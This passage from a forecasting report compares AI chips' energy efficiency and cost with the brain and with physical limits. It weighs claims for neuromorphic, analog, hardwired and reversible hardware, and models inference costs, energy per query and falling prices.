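The fast pace in the last row includes some gains that can't happen again. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for the early years. Their trend therefore includes the switch to 16 bits and the introduction in 2017 of tensor cores, circuits built for multiplying matrices. They criticise "Huang's law", the trend Nvidia favours, because it goes further and mixes precisions from 16 bits down to 4, which almost doubles the apparent rate of progress. Designers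 can't keep making gains this way, since four bits can be halved only twice more.

If their efficiency improves by 29% to 40% a year, ordinary chips would reach the central estimate of the ceiling in the 2040s. Because the ceiling is uncertain, reaching it could take between 11 and 21 years at the faster rate. With the roadmap's values for wires and voltage, the gains would run out in seven or eight years. All these dates are too early if progress slows near the limit.

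The US Department of Energy has a more ambitious target, a 100-fold gain in ten years and a 1,000-fold gain in twenty, as Mamaluy and colleagues note. The 1,000-fold goal is well beyond the central ceiling, so it would probably need a different kind of hardware.

### Chips, brains and limits on one scale

The figures for chips, the brain and the two ceilings are comparable only at the same precision. The table uses 8 bits, so it lists the CMOS ceiling at a quarter of its 4-bit value. The Landauer-based figure comes from Forethought, and the low end of its range is based on counting erasures in real circuits.

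| | FLOP/J at 8 bits | Range | Multiple of Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin at peak speed | 9 × 10^12 | 7.6 × 10^12 to 9.7 × 10^12 | 1 |
| Brain, at 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts | 5 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15 | 6 |
| CMOS ceiling | 1.2 × 10^15 | 2.4 × 10^14 to 6 × 10^15 | 130 |
| Landauer-based ceiling | 3 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^19 | 3 million |

On the central estimate, chips are already within about a factor of ten of the brain's energy efficiency. Rubin would use 100 to 130 watts to do 10^15 operations a second, compared with the brain's 20 watts. The gap is about threefold if 4-bit arithmetic is good enough, but more than twentyfold at 16 bits. It also widens when a chip runs below its peak speed. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would close a sixfold gap in about five years and a tenfold gap in about seven.

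The efficiency limit for CMOS chips is about 24 times the brain's efficiency, so an ordinary chip might eventually do the brain's work on roughly one watt. This is fairly close to Cannell's view that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the limit for conventional machines, although Ho and colleagues reached their figure differently.

These conclusions depend heavily on the estimate of the brain's computation. If 10^13 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, Rubin is already about 17 times as efficient as the brain. If it takes 10^17 FLOP/s, the brain is more than 500 times as efficient as Rubin and about four times as efficient as the CMOS ceiling allows, so ordinary chips would probably never catch up. The extreme estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s would put the brain above even the Landauer-based ceiling, so no computer that erases information in the usual way could do the brain's work on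 20 watts.

### How much computation a dollar buys

The chips themselves are the larger part of the bill. Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years.

Epoch AI calculated performance per dollar by dividing the total performance of all chips sold each quarter by the amount buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. It multiplied each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that runs twice as fast at half the precision doesn't score higher. This makes the trend more trustworthy than one that mixes precisions.

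The series covers only twelve quarters, though, and growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose just 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A longer comparison gives the overall rate some support, since Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016, which also works out at about 49% a year.

Part of a chip's price is profit. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI counts what Google pays to have its chips made, while Nvidia's prices include a large margin. Competition could therefore make computation cheaper even if the chips don't improve.

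Energy would eventually limit this trend, even if chips were free. If chips reached the central estimate of the CMOS efficiency ceiling, a dollar of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour would pay for about 10^22 16-bit operations. An H100 running at full speed does about 3.5 × 10^18 per dollar of hardware and electricity, some 3,000 times fewer. If operations per dollar kept growing by 49% a year, they would reach that limit in about 20 years.

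## Judging claims for brain-like, analog and reversible hardware

Other kinds of hardware might achieve the 200-fold gain still open to ordinary chips sooner than the 2040s, or go beyond it. Engineers have designed several kinds and built prototypes of most of them, and the energy savings they report range from 30% to a factor of ten million. Five questions help a forecaster decide how much such a number is worth:

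1. Did someone measure the gain on a working chip, or does it come from a simulation or a formula?
2. How large was the model?
3. Which chip was the baseline, and was it running the way its owner would normally run it?
4. Were the two systems equally accurate?
5. Does the figure cover the whole system, including memory and host computers?

The biggest problem is the baseline, usually because of batching. A GPU, the general-purpose AI chip that Nvidia and AMD sell, can serve many users together by fetching each of the model's weights from memory once and using it for all their requests. With a single user, it fetches the same weights to produce just one token.

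*Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker 2 Neuromorphic Chip* (2023) compares SpiNNaker 2, a brain-like chip, with Nvidia's A100 on a network that recognises gestures, which was 96.83% accurate on both. With one input at a time, SpiNNaker 2 used 0.023 joules per input and the A100 used 0.067, so SpiNNaker 2 was about three times as efficient. With six inputs at once, the A100 used 0.011 joules per input and SpiNNaker 2 still used 0.023, so the A100 was about twice as efficient. The A100 was at least 55 times faster in both cases.

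### Spiking chips

Intel's Loihi 2 is a research chip designed for networks that communicate in spikes, as neurons do. Each of its 120 cores has its own memory next to its arithmetic circuits, so data travels only a short distance. Cores send messages only for nonzero values and can skip the arithmetic for zeros.

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports running a language model with 370 million parameters on 24 Loihi 2 chips. Every weight in the model is −1, 0 or 1, so additions and subtractions replace most multiplications. The chips' measured energy use was 405 millijoules per token when the model was writing. Comparable models on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras, used 719 to 1,200 millijoules, so Loihi 2 used roughly a third to a half as much energy.

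This was measured on real hardware, but the comparison is weaker on the other questions. The Loihi model averaged 39.6% on six multiple-choice tests where guessing would score about 33%, while one of the Jetson models, Qwen with 500 million parameters, scored 51.1%. The Jetson models ran at 16-bit precision and would have used less energy at lower precision. The Loihi measurement leaves out the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, which would need another seven chips.

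When writing one token at a time for a single user, the same model used 10 joules per token on an H100, about 25 times as much as on Loihi 2. But the H100 can process the tokens of a text together when reading, and it used only 0.9 millijoules per token to read a 16,000-token text. That is about 11,000 times less than it used for writing, and about a quarter of the 3.7 millijoules per token that Loihi 2 used for reading.

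In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained this model to set more of its internal values to zero, which let it skip about 80% of its arithmetic on the chip. GPUs can't easily skip arithmetic this way, because their threads run in lockstep and their memory is built to deliver long, unbroken stretches of data. The projected energy is 75 millijoules per token, down by a factor of 5.4. This projection comes from a formula that assumes time and energy fall in proportion to the arithmetic skipped, and no one has measured it on a chip. The model's average score on four tests also fell from 41.9% to 39.7%, which erased about a fifth of its margin over guessing.

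The headline comparison with the Jetson, 37 times the speed and a sixteenth of the energy, is for reading a 500-token text, where the Jetson did worst. At 8,000 tokens, the projected advantage over the same Qwen model is six times the speed and a quarter of the energy.

Intel's largest Loihi 2 system, Hala Point, has 1,152 chips and can simulate a billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. That is about 1% of the brain's neurons and at most roughly a thousandth of its synapses. If 370 million parameters take up 31 chips, all of Hala Point could hold a model with about 14 billion parameters.

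### Memory beside computation

The only brain-like feature of IBM's NorthPole is that it keeps memory next to computation. Otherwise it is an ordinary digital chip that multiplies matrices at low precision. Because it holds all of a model's weights on the chip, it doesn't have to fetch them from separate memory, which uses much of a GPU's energy.

NorthPole's reported advantage depends heavily on the baseline. According to NAND Research (2023), it was 25 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's V100 on image recognition, but only about five times as efficient as the newer H100. *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Modha, 2024) reported that, for a language model with 3 billion parameters, NorthPole was 72.7 times as energy-efficient as a GPU when both were set up to respond as fast as possible. Against a GPU set up to save energy, the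 main reported gain was in speed, with NorthPole responding 46.9 times faster.

Energy per token also depends on how much of the system is counted. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a server whose 16 NorthPole cards draw 672 watts while producing 28,356 tokens a second from the 3-billion-parameter model, or 24 millijoules per token. This figure excludes the server's processors, memory and fans. A full rack of 18 servers draws 30 kilowatts and can serve about 500,000 tokens a second, or 60 millijoules per token.

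The rack is much less efficient with a larger model. It can run three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each serving 28 users at 2.8 milliseconds per token. That is 30,000 tokens a second at one joule per token, or 17 times the smaller model's energy per token for a model less than three times as large. Each copy occupies 84 cards instead of 16 but still serves only 28 users, because the cards also have to store every user's conversation. The rack then runs at less than 1% of its peak speed. NorthPole answers very quickly, but these figures don't make it an efficient way to produce tokens.

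### Chips with one model built in

The Toronto startup Taalas goes further and builds a model's weights into the chip's circuits, so the chip never has to load them. Its first chip, the HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024. It produces 16,960 tokens a second on about 200 watts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026). That is about 12 millijoules per token for the chip alone. Taalas rates the server that houses it at 2.5 kilowatts, so the whole system's energy per token depends on how many chips share that power.

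Taalas put the HC1 at 73 times the speed of Nvidia's H200 with a tenth of the power, as CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) reports. These figures don't imply a 730-fold energy saving, because the 73 is the ratio of speeds for one user, and an H200 can serve many users at once. Taalas's founder, Bajic, also concedes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that storing the weights at 3 and 6 bits made the model's answers somewhat worse.

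*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for a similar system that runs a much larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss with 120 billion parameters. The pattern of wires above the transistors encodes each weight, so the system's 16 chips share most of their masks, the stencils used to print a chip. In simulation, the system produces 36 tokens per joule, 1,047 times as many as an H100.

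The paper's H100 produced 45 tokens a second. Its memory can read all 60 gigabytes of the model's weights 56 times a second, so a single user should get about 56 tokens a second, and probably more, since the model uses only a fraction of its weights for each token. A GPU serving customers would produce far more by batching requests from many users. The paper also finds an 8.6-fold cost advantage over three years with yearly model updates. That advantage would disappear if each H100 produced about 390 tokens a second, enough for roughly nine users at 45 each.

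Even so, the design is informative about costs. Electricity accounts for only $190,000 of the three-year total of $186 million, and nearly all the rest is the one-time cost of designing and making the first set of chips. Each new version of the model would cost another $44 million. Building the weights into the chips removes the energy needed to fetch them, but the chips still need power for other functions. The built-in weights use only a quarter of each chip's power, while conversation memory, links between chips and other circuits use the rest.

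### Measured results on one scale

Language models do about two operations per parameter for each token, which makes it possible to convert the measurements to the units used for brains and chips:

| System | Model and precision | Energy per token | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, writing | 370 million parameters, mostly 8-bit and 16-bit | 405 mJ | 2 × 10^9 |
| Loihi 2, reading | Same | 3.7 mJ | 2 × 10^11 |
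| H100, reading | Same model at 16-bit | 0.9 mJ | 8 × 10^11 |
| NorthPole rack | 3 billion, 4-bit | 60 mJ | 1 × 10^11 |
| NorthPole rack | 8 billion, 4-bit and 8-bit | 1,000 mJ | 2 × 10^10 |
| Taalas HC1, chip only | 8 billion, 3-bit and 6-bit weights | 12 mJ | 1.4 × 10^12 |

None of these chips comes near the brain's estimated 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. The most efficient, Taalas's HC1, does about as many operations per joule as Rubin would at 7% to 9% of its peak 4-bit speed. The comparison is a little unfair to the HC1 because Rubin uses a newer manufacturing process, but a buyer choosing between them would make the same comparison. A GPU with enough simultaneous users could plausibly reach that share of its peak speed.

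### Analog and probabilistic chips

An analog chip can store a weight as an electrical property of a memory cell. When a voltage representing the input reaches the cell, the current that flows is the product of the two. Currents from many cells add up on a shared wire, so the chip multiplies and sums in one step without moving the weights. The weakness is precision. As with Cannell's synapses, noise makes each extra bit expensive, and the chip usually has to convert its results back into digital form. (An analog multiplication isn't a floating-point operation either, which matters for rules written in FLOP.)

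*Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (2024), published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2025, describes the best-known recent design. The design computes attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with the earlier ones. It stores the earlier tokens as charge in "gain cells", which are quick to rewrite, and passes results along as timed pulses to avoid the digital conversion. The review *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) puts the design's energy saving at up to four orders of magnitude compared with GPUs.

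That figure is for a simulated circuit and a language model at about the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model. It covers only attention. If attention took a third of a model's energy, cutting that share 10,000-fold would make the whole model only 1.5 times as efficient. The saving would be larger for very long texts, where attention takes a bigger share.

Probabilistic chips use electrical noise as a source of randomness. A GPU calculates random numbers, whereas a noisy circuit that settles into one state or another produces them with very little energy. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) recommends these chips for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

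*Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) credits the startup Extropic with a 10,000-fold gain over a GPU on Fashion-MNIST, a set of tiny pictures of clothes, reduced here to black and white. The paper attributes the gain to a chip Extropic had made, but Extropic got that figure in 2025 by simulating a larger design. The paper's own ten-million-fold gain is theoretical. The paper also explains that such results may not carry over to large models because circuits of this kind connect mainly to their neighbours, and connecting each of 10,000 features to every other would take about 100 million wires.

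*From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) reports that probabilistic computers already run on reprogrammable digital chips, but that the gains from purpose-built magnetic devices are still projections. Neither kind of hardware would help language models much, because an 8-billion-parameter model does about 16 billion ordinary arithmetic operations for each token and then makes one random choice. Making that choice more efficiently would save almost nothing unless developers switched to a different kind of model.

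### Reversible chips

A reversible chip avoids erasing information and also recovers the charge that an ordinary chip would turn into heat. The British company Vaire, where Michael Frank now works, has built a test chip called Ice River in which a resonator passes energy back and forth between clock cycles, like a pendulum. It used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for the chip's adding circuit, which would also mean a saving of about 30% if the factor is the ordinary chip's energy divided by Ice River's.

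Ice River is a working device that demonstrates the principle, but it has not run an AI model. Its logic consists of adders and simple storage circuits. Vaire's Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had deliberately left these circuits unoptimised. The baseline is an equivalent circuit rather than a modern AI chip.

Earley argues that halving the clock speed cuts a chip's power to a quarter, so twice as many chips can do the same AI work for half the electricity, as FirstPrinciples explains. Quanta Magazine notes that cooler chips could also sit closer together, saving space, materials and time spent moving data. But the extra hardware is an obstacle, as it is for Bennett's machine. At an H100's prices, a second chip would add 93 cents an hour in hardware costs and save about 5 cents an hour in electricity.

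### Why GPUs still do most of the work

Batching removes much of the advantage of keeping weights close to the arithmetic, because a busy GPU uses each weight it fetches for many users. The new chips still have a clear advantage where there is only one user, as in a robot or a hearing aid, or where someone will pay for very fast answers.

Chips like NorthPole also need far more silicon to hold a model. Each NorthPole chip has 224 megabytes of memory, compared with 80 gigabytes for an H100. DeBole and colleagues calculate that gpt-oss with 120 billion parameters would need 440 NorthPole cards in two racks. Its 4-bit weights fit on a single H100. On-chip memory avoids moving data long distances, but it uses much more area per bit than the separate memory chips that GPUs use.

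Software is another obstacle. Abreu and colleagues had to write low-level code for Loihi 2 and approximate functions that the chip lacks. The NorthPole team wrote its own driver and runtime, and fine-tunes models to work at low precision. Kwon (2026), in *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*, reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expects GPUs to keep most of the AI chip market because they are flexible enough to support new models. Taalas needs about two months to turn a new model into a chip. That is fast for the chip industry, but a leading model may have a successor within a few months.

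Today's algorithms also suit GPUs, partly because researchers develop them on GPUs. Transformers, the design behind most language models, consist largely of big matrix multiplications. Loihi 2 needed a different kind of model, which scored slightly below a transformer of the same size in Abreu's tests. A brain-like chip might do much better with algorithms designed for it, but someone would have to invent them and train a large model to show that they work.

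The GPUs used as a baseline also keep improving. On image recognition, NorthPole had a 25-fold lead over the V100 but a fivefold lead over the H100, which was released five years later.

### How much weight to give these gains

Spiking chips, NorthPole and chips with built-in weights all use ordinary CMOS transistors. They could get closer to the CMOS ceiling by moving less data, but they can't pass it. Large companies are already licensing or buying this kind of technology. Nvidia reportedly paid $20 billion in December 2025 to license technology from Groq, which keeps weights in on-chip memory. AMD (2026) agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to combine its technology with GPUs. Any gains will therefore tend to appear in the ordinary trend for AI chips, and a forecaster who adds a separate bonus for them risks counting them twice.

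Chips with built-in weights are the most likely exception. The HC1 works, and Taalas plans a second generation for models of around 20 billion parameters. A forecaster might reasonably give a one-in-four chance that by the early 2030s such chips will make popular, stable models three to ten times cheaper to run than the GPU trend implies. The gain would be smaller for the newest models, because a developer who replaces a model every few months can't spread the cost of new masks over much use.

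Reversible, analog and probabilistic chips could in principle pass the ceiling, but the evidence for them is limited to a 30% saving on an adder and simulations of small models. The central forecast should include no gain from them before 2040. There is roughly a 5% chance by 2035, and perhaps a 20% chance by 2045, that one of them will run a large language model at equal quality on a tenth of the energy used by the best ordinary chips, counting the whole system. These odds are a judgement, and should rise sharply if one of these chips is measured using less energy than a fully batched GPU on a model of several billion parameters.

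Electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost, so even a tenfold cut in energy use would lower the total by only about 6%, plus some savings on cooling and power equipment. The cut would matter far more to an operator short of power, who could then run ten times as many copies of a model on the same supply.

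## Measuring what today's models use

Forecasters can also work from the models already in use. A language model's design determines how much arithmetic it does for each token, so anyone who knows its size can count its operations without guessing about neurons. Turning that count into a cost is harder, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

### Operations per token

To produce a token, a model multiplies each weight it uses by an input and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per weight:

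**operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters**

The active parameters are the weights the model uses for that token. In a dense model, such as Meta's Llama 3, every weight is active. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into groups, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The rule leaves out most of the arithmetic for attention, which grows with the length of the text.

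Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters. Each token takes 2 × 10^11 operations, so at 50 tokens a second the model does 10^13 FLOP/s. That is a hundredth of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, even though 50 tokens a second is about 2,250 words a minute, far faster than anyone talks. The 100 billion is an assumption, since developers often keep the sizes of their leading models secret. If the true number is twice as large, the FLOP/s figure doubles too.

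The model needs 10^13 FLOP/s, which is 1% of an H100's rated 16-bit speed. At about a dollar per chip-hour, it would cost one cent an hour to run, or six cents per million tokens.

Real prices have been much higher than this method predicts. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour. At that rent, counting 16-bit operations gives 0.9 cents per million tokens for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 7.8 cents for the 70-billion-parameter version. In 2024 the fastest service running them on GPUs charged 20 and 90 cents, or 22 and 12 times as much. Erdil estimates that the seller's markup over chip rental accounts for less than a factor of two. Most of the rest comes from idle arithmetic units.

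### Fetching the weights

Erdil's simplest model compares the time a chip takes to fetch the weights from memory with the time the arithmetic takes, and assumes that the chip does both at once:

**time per token = the longer of (size of the weights ÷ memory speed) and (2 × parameters × users ÷ FLOP/s)**

At 8-bit precision, a dense model with 100 billion parameters takes up 100 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s. Together they read about 6 terabytes a second from memory, so reading all the weights once takes 17 milliseconds and a single user gets at most 60 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token takes only 0.05 milliseconds, so utilisation is about 0.3%. Serving one user at 50 tokens a second therefore occupies both H100s, which together cost about two dollars an hour. An estimate based only on the number of 8-bit operations would be half a cent an hour.

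Utilisation is no better for a larger model. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters running on 20 H100s. Fetching the weights takes 27 milliseconds and the arithmetic again takes 0.05 milliseconds, so utilisation is about 0.2%, before counting the time spent on communication between the chips.

Batching spreads the fetching over many users, and each extra user is almost free until the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching. Setting the two times equal gives the best number of users:

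**best batch = bytes per weight × FLOP/s ÷ (2 × memory speed)**

For an H100 at 8 bits, this comes to about 330 users. Adding users up to that number lowers the cost per token without slowing anyone down. Beyond it, everyone waits longer and the cost per token stops falling. The number of parameters cancels out, so small and large models need the same number of users. Companies with many customers can fill their batches, but someone running a private copy of the same model usually can't.

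Mixture-of-experts models need even more users. Tokens from different users go to different experts, so a busy chip has to fetch nearly all the weights, although each token uses only a few of them. If a tenth of the weights are active, the best batch is about ten times as large, or 3,300 users. Forecasters therefore need two parameter counts for such a model, the active count to estimate arithmetic and the total to estimate memory traffic for a large batch. Using the total for both would overstate the arithmetic tenfold.

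### Trading speed against cost

An operator can also make a model faster by splitting it across more chips, so that each fetches a smaller share of the weights. But the chips have to combine their partial results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes about a microsecond per step. Beyond some number of chips, these delays outweigh the time saved. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers at 16 bits, Erdil's formula gives that number as 25 to 30 H100s and the top speed as a little over 200 tokens a second. Running at top speed costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest setup.

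That calculation assumes full batches, and a real service pays far more for speed when its batches are small. MLCommons, an industry group that runs chip benchmarks, published results in November 2026 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a system built from Rubin chips. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two of them:

| | 5 requests at once | 1,536 requests at once |
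|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, all users | 804 | 48,929 |
| Tokens per second, each user | 161 | 32 |
| Time within which 90% of requests got a first token | 0.2 seconds | 9.2 seconds |

If both setups cost the same per hour, a token costs one-sixtieth as much in the crowded one, but each user gets a fifth of the speed and may wait nine seconds for an answer to begin. A forecast that combined the speed in the first column with the cost in the second would describe a service that neither setup can provide.

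### Storing the conversation

As a model writes, it also stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. The chip has to fetch these results for every new token. Users in a batch can share the work of fetching the weights, but they can't share most of this work because their conversations differ. The stored results also fill memory that could have served more users, which is why a NorthPole rack could serve only 28 users with each copy of an 8-billion-parameter model.

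This matters most for agents, models that work through a task in many steps. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* describes a benchmark based on recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The median request had 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output. Most of the input was context from earlier steps, and in a typical session it describes, 92.6% of the input came from storage. At that rate, the model would still have to process about 10,500 new input tokens in a median request, 24 times as many as it writes. Counting only the output would miss about 96% of the arithmetic. However, each input token costs less than an output token because the model can process new input in parallel.

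How an operator stores context can change the cost as much as a new generation of chips. The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran 512 simultaneous coding sessions with an open model on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. According to Nexithon Technologies, keeping old context in shared flash storage, instead of only in the chips' own memory, raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold. Without the flash storage, 60% of the input processing repeated work the server had already done. Both companies profit from such results, but their test was better than most because they ran each setup for eight hours on realistic work.

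### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

If memory and communication limit a service, a chip's FLOP/s is a poor guide to how much inference it can do. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for arithmetic, memory and communication between chips. The index holds the workload fixed and scores each chip against the GB300, a leading Nvidia chip of the generation before Rubin.

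On the agent work that Li models, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 but only 2.5 times its 8-bit FLOP/s, so it does ten times as much work per unit of rated speed. No chip can exceed its rated speed, so if both chips work at 8 bits, the H100 must be running at a tenth of its rated speed or less. Much of the gain comes from the connections between chips. The B300 uses the same silicon as the GB300, but Nvidia links B300s in groups of eight and GB300s in groups of 72, and each GB300 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300.

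Long contexts probably explain much of the 25-fold gap, since they strain the H100's smaller memory. The gap is narrower on shorter requests. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in which Nvidia's B200, a close relative of the GB300, produced at most 2.8 to 3.4 times as many tokens as an H100.

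Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales to get the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity mentioned earlier. Computing capacity at 8-bit precision grew 2.6-fold over the same period, so agent capacity per unit of rated speed rose by about 77%. A projection of agent capacity from FLOP/s alone would have been too low by a factor of 1.8 after one year, and would be too low by a factor of three after two years if the same thing happened again.

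That extra growth can't continue indefinitely, because it comes from putting idle arithmetic units to work. Once a chip is busy nearly all the time, its output can rise only if it gets more arithmetic units or each operation takes fewer resources.

### Energy per query

Oviedo and colleagues, all of whom work at Microsoft, estimated how much energy a large chat service uses to answer one query. They later published the study in the journal *Joule*. Their formula needs no count of operations:

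**energy per query = server power × building overhead × tokens written ÷ tokens per second**

The server has eight H100s and can draw up to 10.2 kilowatts, but typically draws about 70% of that. Cooling and power distribution add between 5% and 40%. The figures for tokens per second come from Nvidia's benchmarks of fully loaded servers at 8 bits. For three open models with more than 200 billion parameters, the team sampled 10,000 random combinations of these values and of answer lengths, with a median answer of 300 tokens.

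The median was 0.31 watt-hours per query, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.16 to 0.60. A human brain uses 0.31 watt-hours in just under a minute.

Google and OpenAI, which can measure their own services, gave similar figures in 2025 for the energy used per request. Google measured 0.24 watt-hours for a typical request to its Gemini apps, and OpenAI's Sam Altman gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query. Google's figure is better supported because it comes from measurements across its whole fleet, while Altman didn't explain how OpenAI got its figure. Neither company gave the length of the answers or the mix of models.

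Independent measurements also support the method. For Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, Oviedo's team estimated 0.39 watt-hours, and two other groups got the equivalent of 0.21. Most published measurements count only the GPUs, so they should be somewhat lower.

Tests that run one request at a time give much higher figures. One such test of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 found about one watt-hour per query after an adjustment for precision, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 from the team's model and from measurements of efficient setups. Oviedo and colleagues found that such estimates overstate the energy use of large services by a factor of 4 to 20. These figures may still be quite accurate for someone running a model alone.

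### What long reasoning does to the average

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before answering. With a median output of 5,000 tokens, the median energy rose 13-fold to 3.91 watt-hours. This is probably too low, because the team assumed servers keep the same speed beyond 4,000 tokens. Oviedo and colleagues explain in the *Joule* version that long answers also reduce the number of users a server can handle at once. One measurement of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, converted to H100s, came to 20.9 watt-hours for answers averaging 11,287 tokens.

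A few long answers can account for most of the energy used. Multiplying the median of 0.31 watt-hours per query by a billion queries a day gives 0.31 gigawatt-hours, but the team's estimate for a billion ordinary queries is 0.73 gigawatt-hours. Uneven demand, spare servers and networking add 31%, and most of the remaining difference comes from long answers, which pull the average above the median. If a tenth of the queries need long reasoning, the total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours, and that tenth uses about 60% of it.

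The study also doesn't cover agents well. It assumes 500 tokens of input and treats 100,000 as an extreme case that would take substantially more energy. The median request in SemiAnalysis's recordings had 142,000. An agent may also make many requests to finish one job, so multiplying 0.31 watt-hours by the number of tasks it completes would give an unreliable estimate of its energy use.

The estimate for the 405-billion-parameter Llama works out to about 4.7 joules for each token written, or 1.7 × 10^11 operations per joule. Counting the 500 input tokens as well raises the efficiency to 4.6 × 10^11. An H100 is rated at about 2.8 × 10^12 operations per joule at 8 bits, so the service achieves 6% to 16% of the chip's rated efficiency. By the central estimate, the brain is 100 to 300 times as efficient as the service. The sixfold gap between the brain and Rubin assumes a newer chip running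 at its full rated speed, so it understates how far real services are from the brain.

Oviedo's team expects techniques already in use or close to it to cut energy per query by a factor of 8 to 20. Better chips and data centres alone would only halve the median energy per query. Better serving software would cut it to about a third, and better models to about a quarter, if the smaller or simpler models remain good enough.

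### Splitting the bill between chips and electricity

At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, 0.31 watt-hours of electricity costs three thousandths of a cent. Renting the chips for the same query costs far more. With typical overhead, the server in the study draws about 8.6 kilowatts, which costs 86 cents an hour, while its eight H100s rent for $16 an hour at Erdil's price.

Capital also costs the owner of a data centre far more than electricity. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Anthropic–Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity. At the 24% annual charge used earlier for the H100, that comes to $8.4 billion a year, which is probably a little high because buildings last longer than chips. Electricity to run the data centre at full power all year would cost about $1 billion.

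| Basis | Cost of chips or capital | Electricity | Electricity's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning one H100, per hour | $0.93 | $0.11 | 11% |
| Renting eight H100s, per hour | $16, with electricity included | $0.86 | 5% |
| New Carlisle, per year | $8.4 billion | $1 billion | 10% |
| Epoch AI's model of a full site, per megawatt-year | $7.9 million, including other costs | $0.59 million | 7% |

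Electricity is 5% to 11% of the total in every case, so a forecaster who treated a limit on energy as a limit on price would predict a price that is far too low.

If the 405-billion-parameter Llama generates 50 tokens a second for one of many users on a fully loaded server, that user's share of the electricity costs about two cents an hour. Counting the operations in the output and pricing them at an H100's full 8-bit speed gives four cents. The user's share of the server's rent is about 44 cents. As estimates of the full cost, the electricity bill is therefore too low by a factor of about 19 and the operation count by a factor of 11. The operation count was too low by a similar factor, about 12, for the 70-billion-parameter Llama in 2024, so multiplying it by ten is a reasonable first correction for a busy chat service on H100s. That correction would be far too small for a private user,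 and agents need a separate estimate.

High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside an AI chip's processor, also makes up much of the chip's component cost. Its share rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to an Epoch AI study summarised on PulseAugur's *epoch.ai* page. If memory stays scarce, running costs could fall more slowly than the price of arithmetic.

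## Measuring how fast prices fall and how much of it is software

The performance per dollar of AI chips grows by about 49% a year, but the price of using a model that reaches a given test score has been falling several-fold a year. Better software explains much of the difference. Shrinking profit margins explain some of it, and benchmarks may exaggerate the fall. A forecaster needs to separate these causes because some will last longer than others. Sellers can cut their margins only so far, while software may still improve a lot.

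### Pricing a fixed level of performance

The simplest measure, the price of one model over time, misses most of the change because developers have usually released a better model at a similar price instead of cutting the price of an old one. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared the two effects using 21,024 posted prices. It found that from January 2025 to July 2026, the prices of individual models fell by about 7% a year, while prices adjusted for capability fell by about 40% a year.

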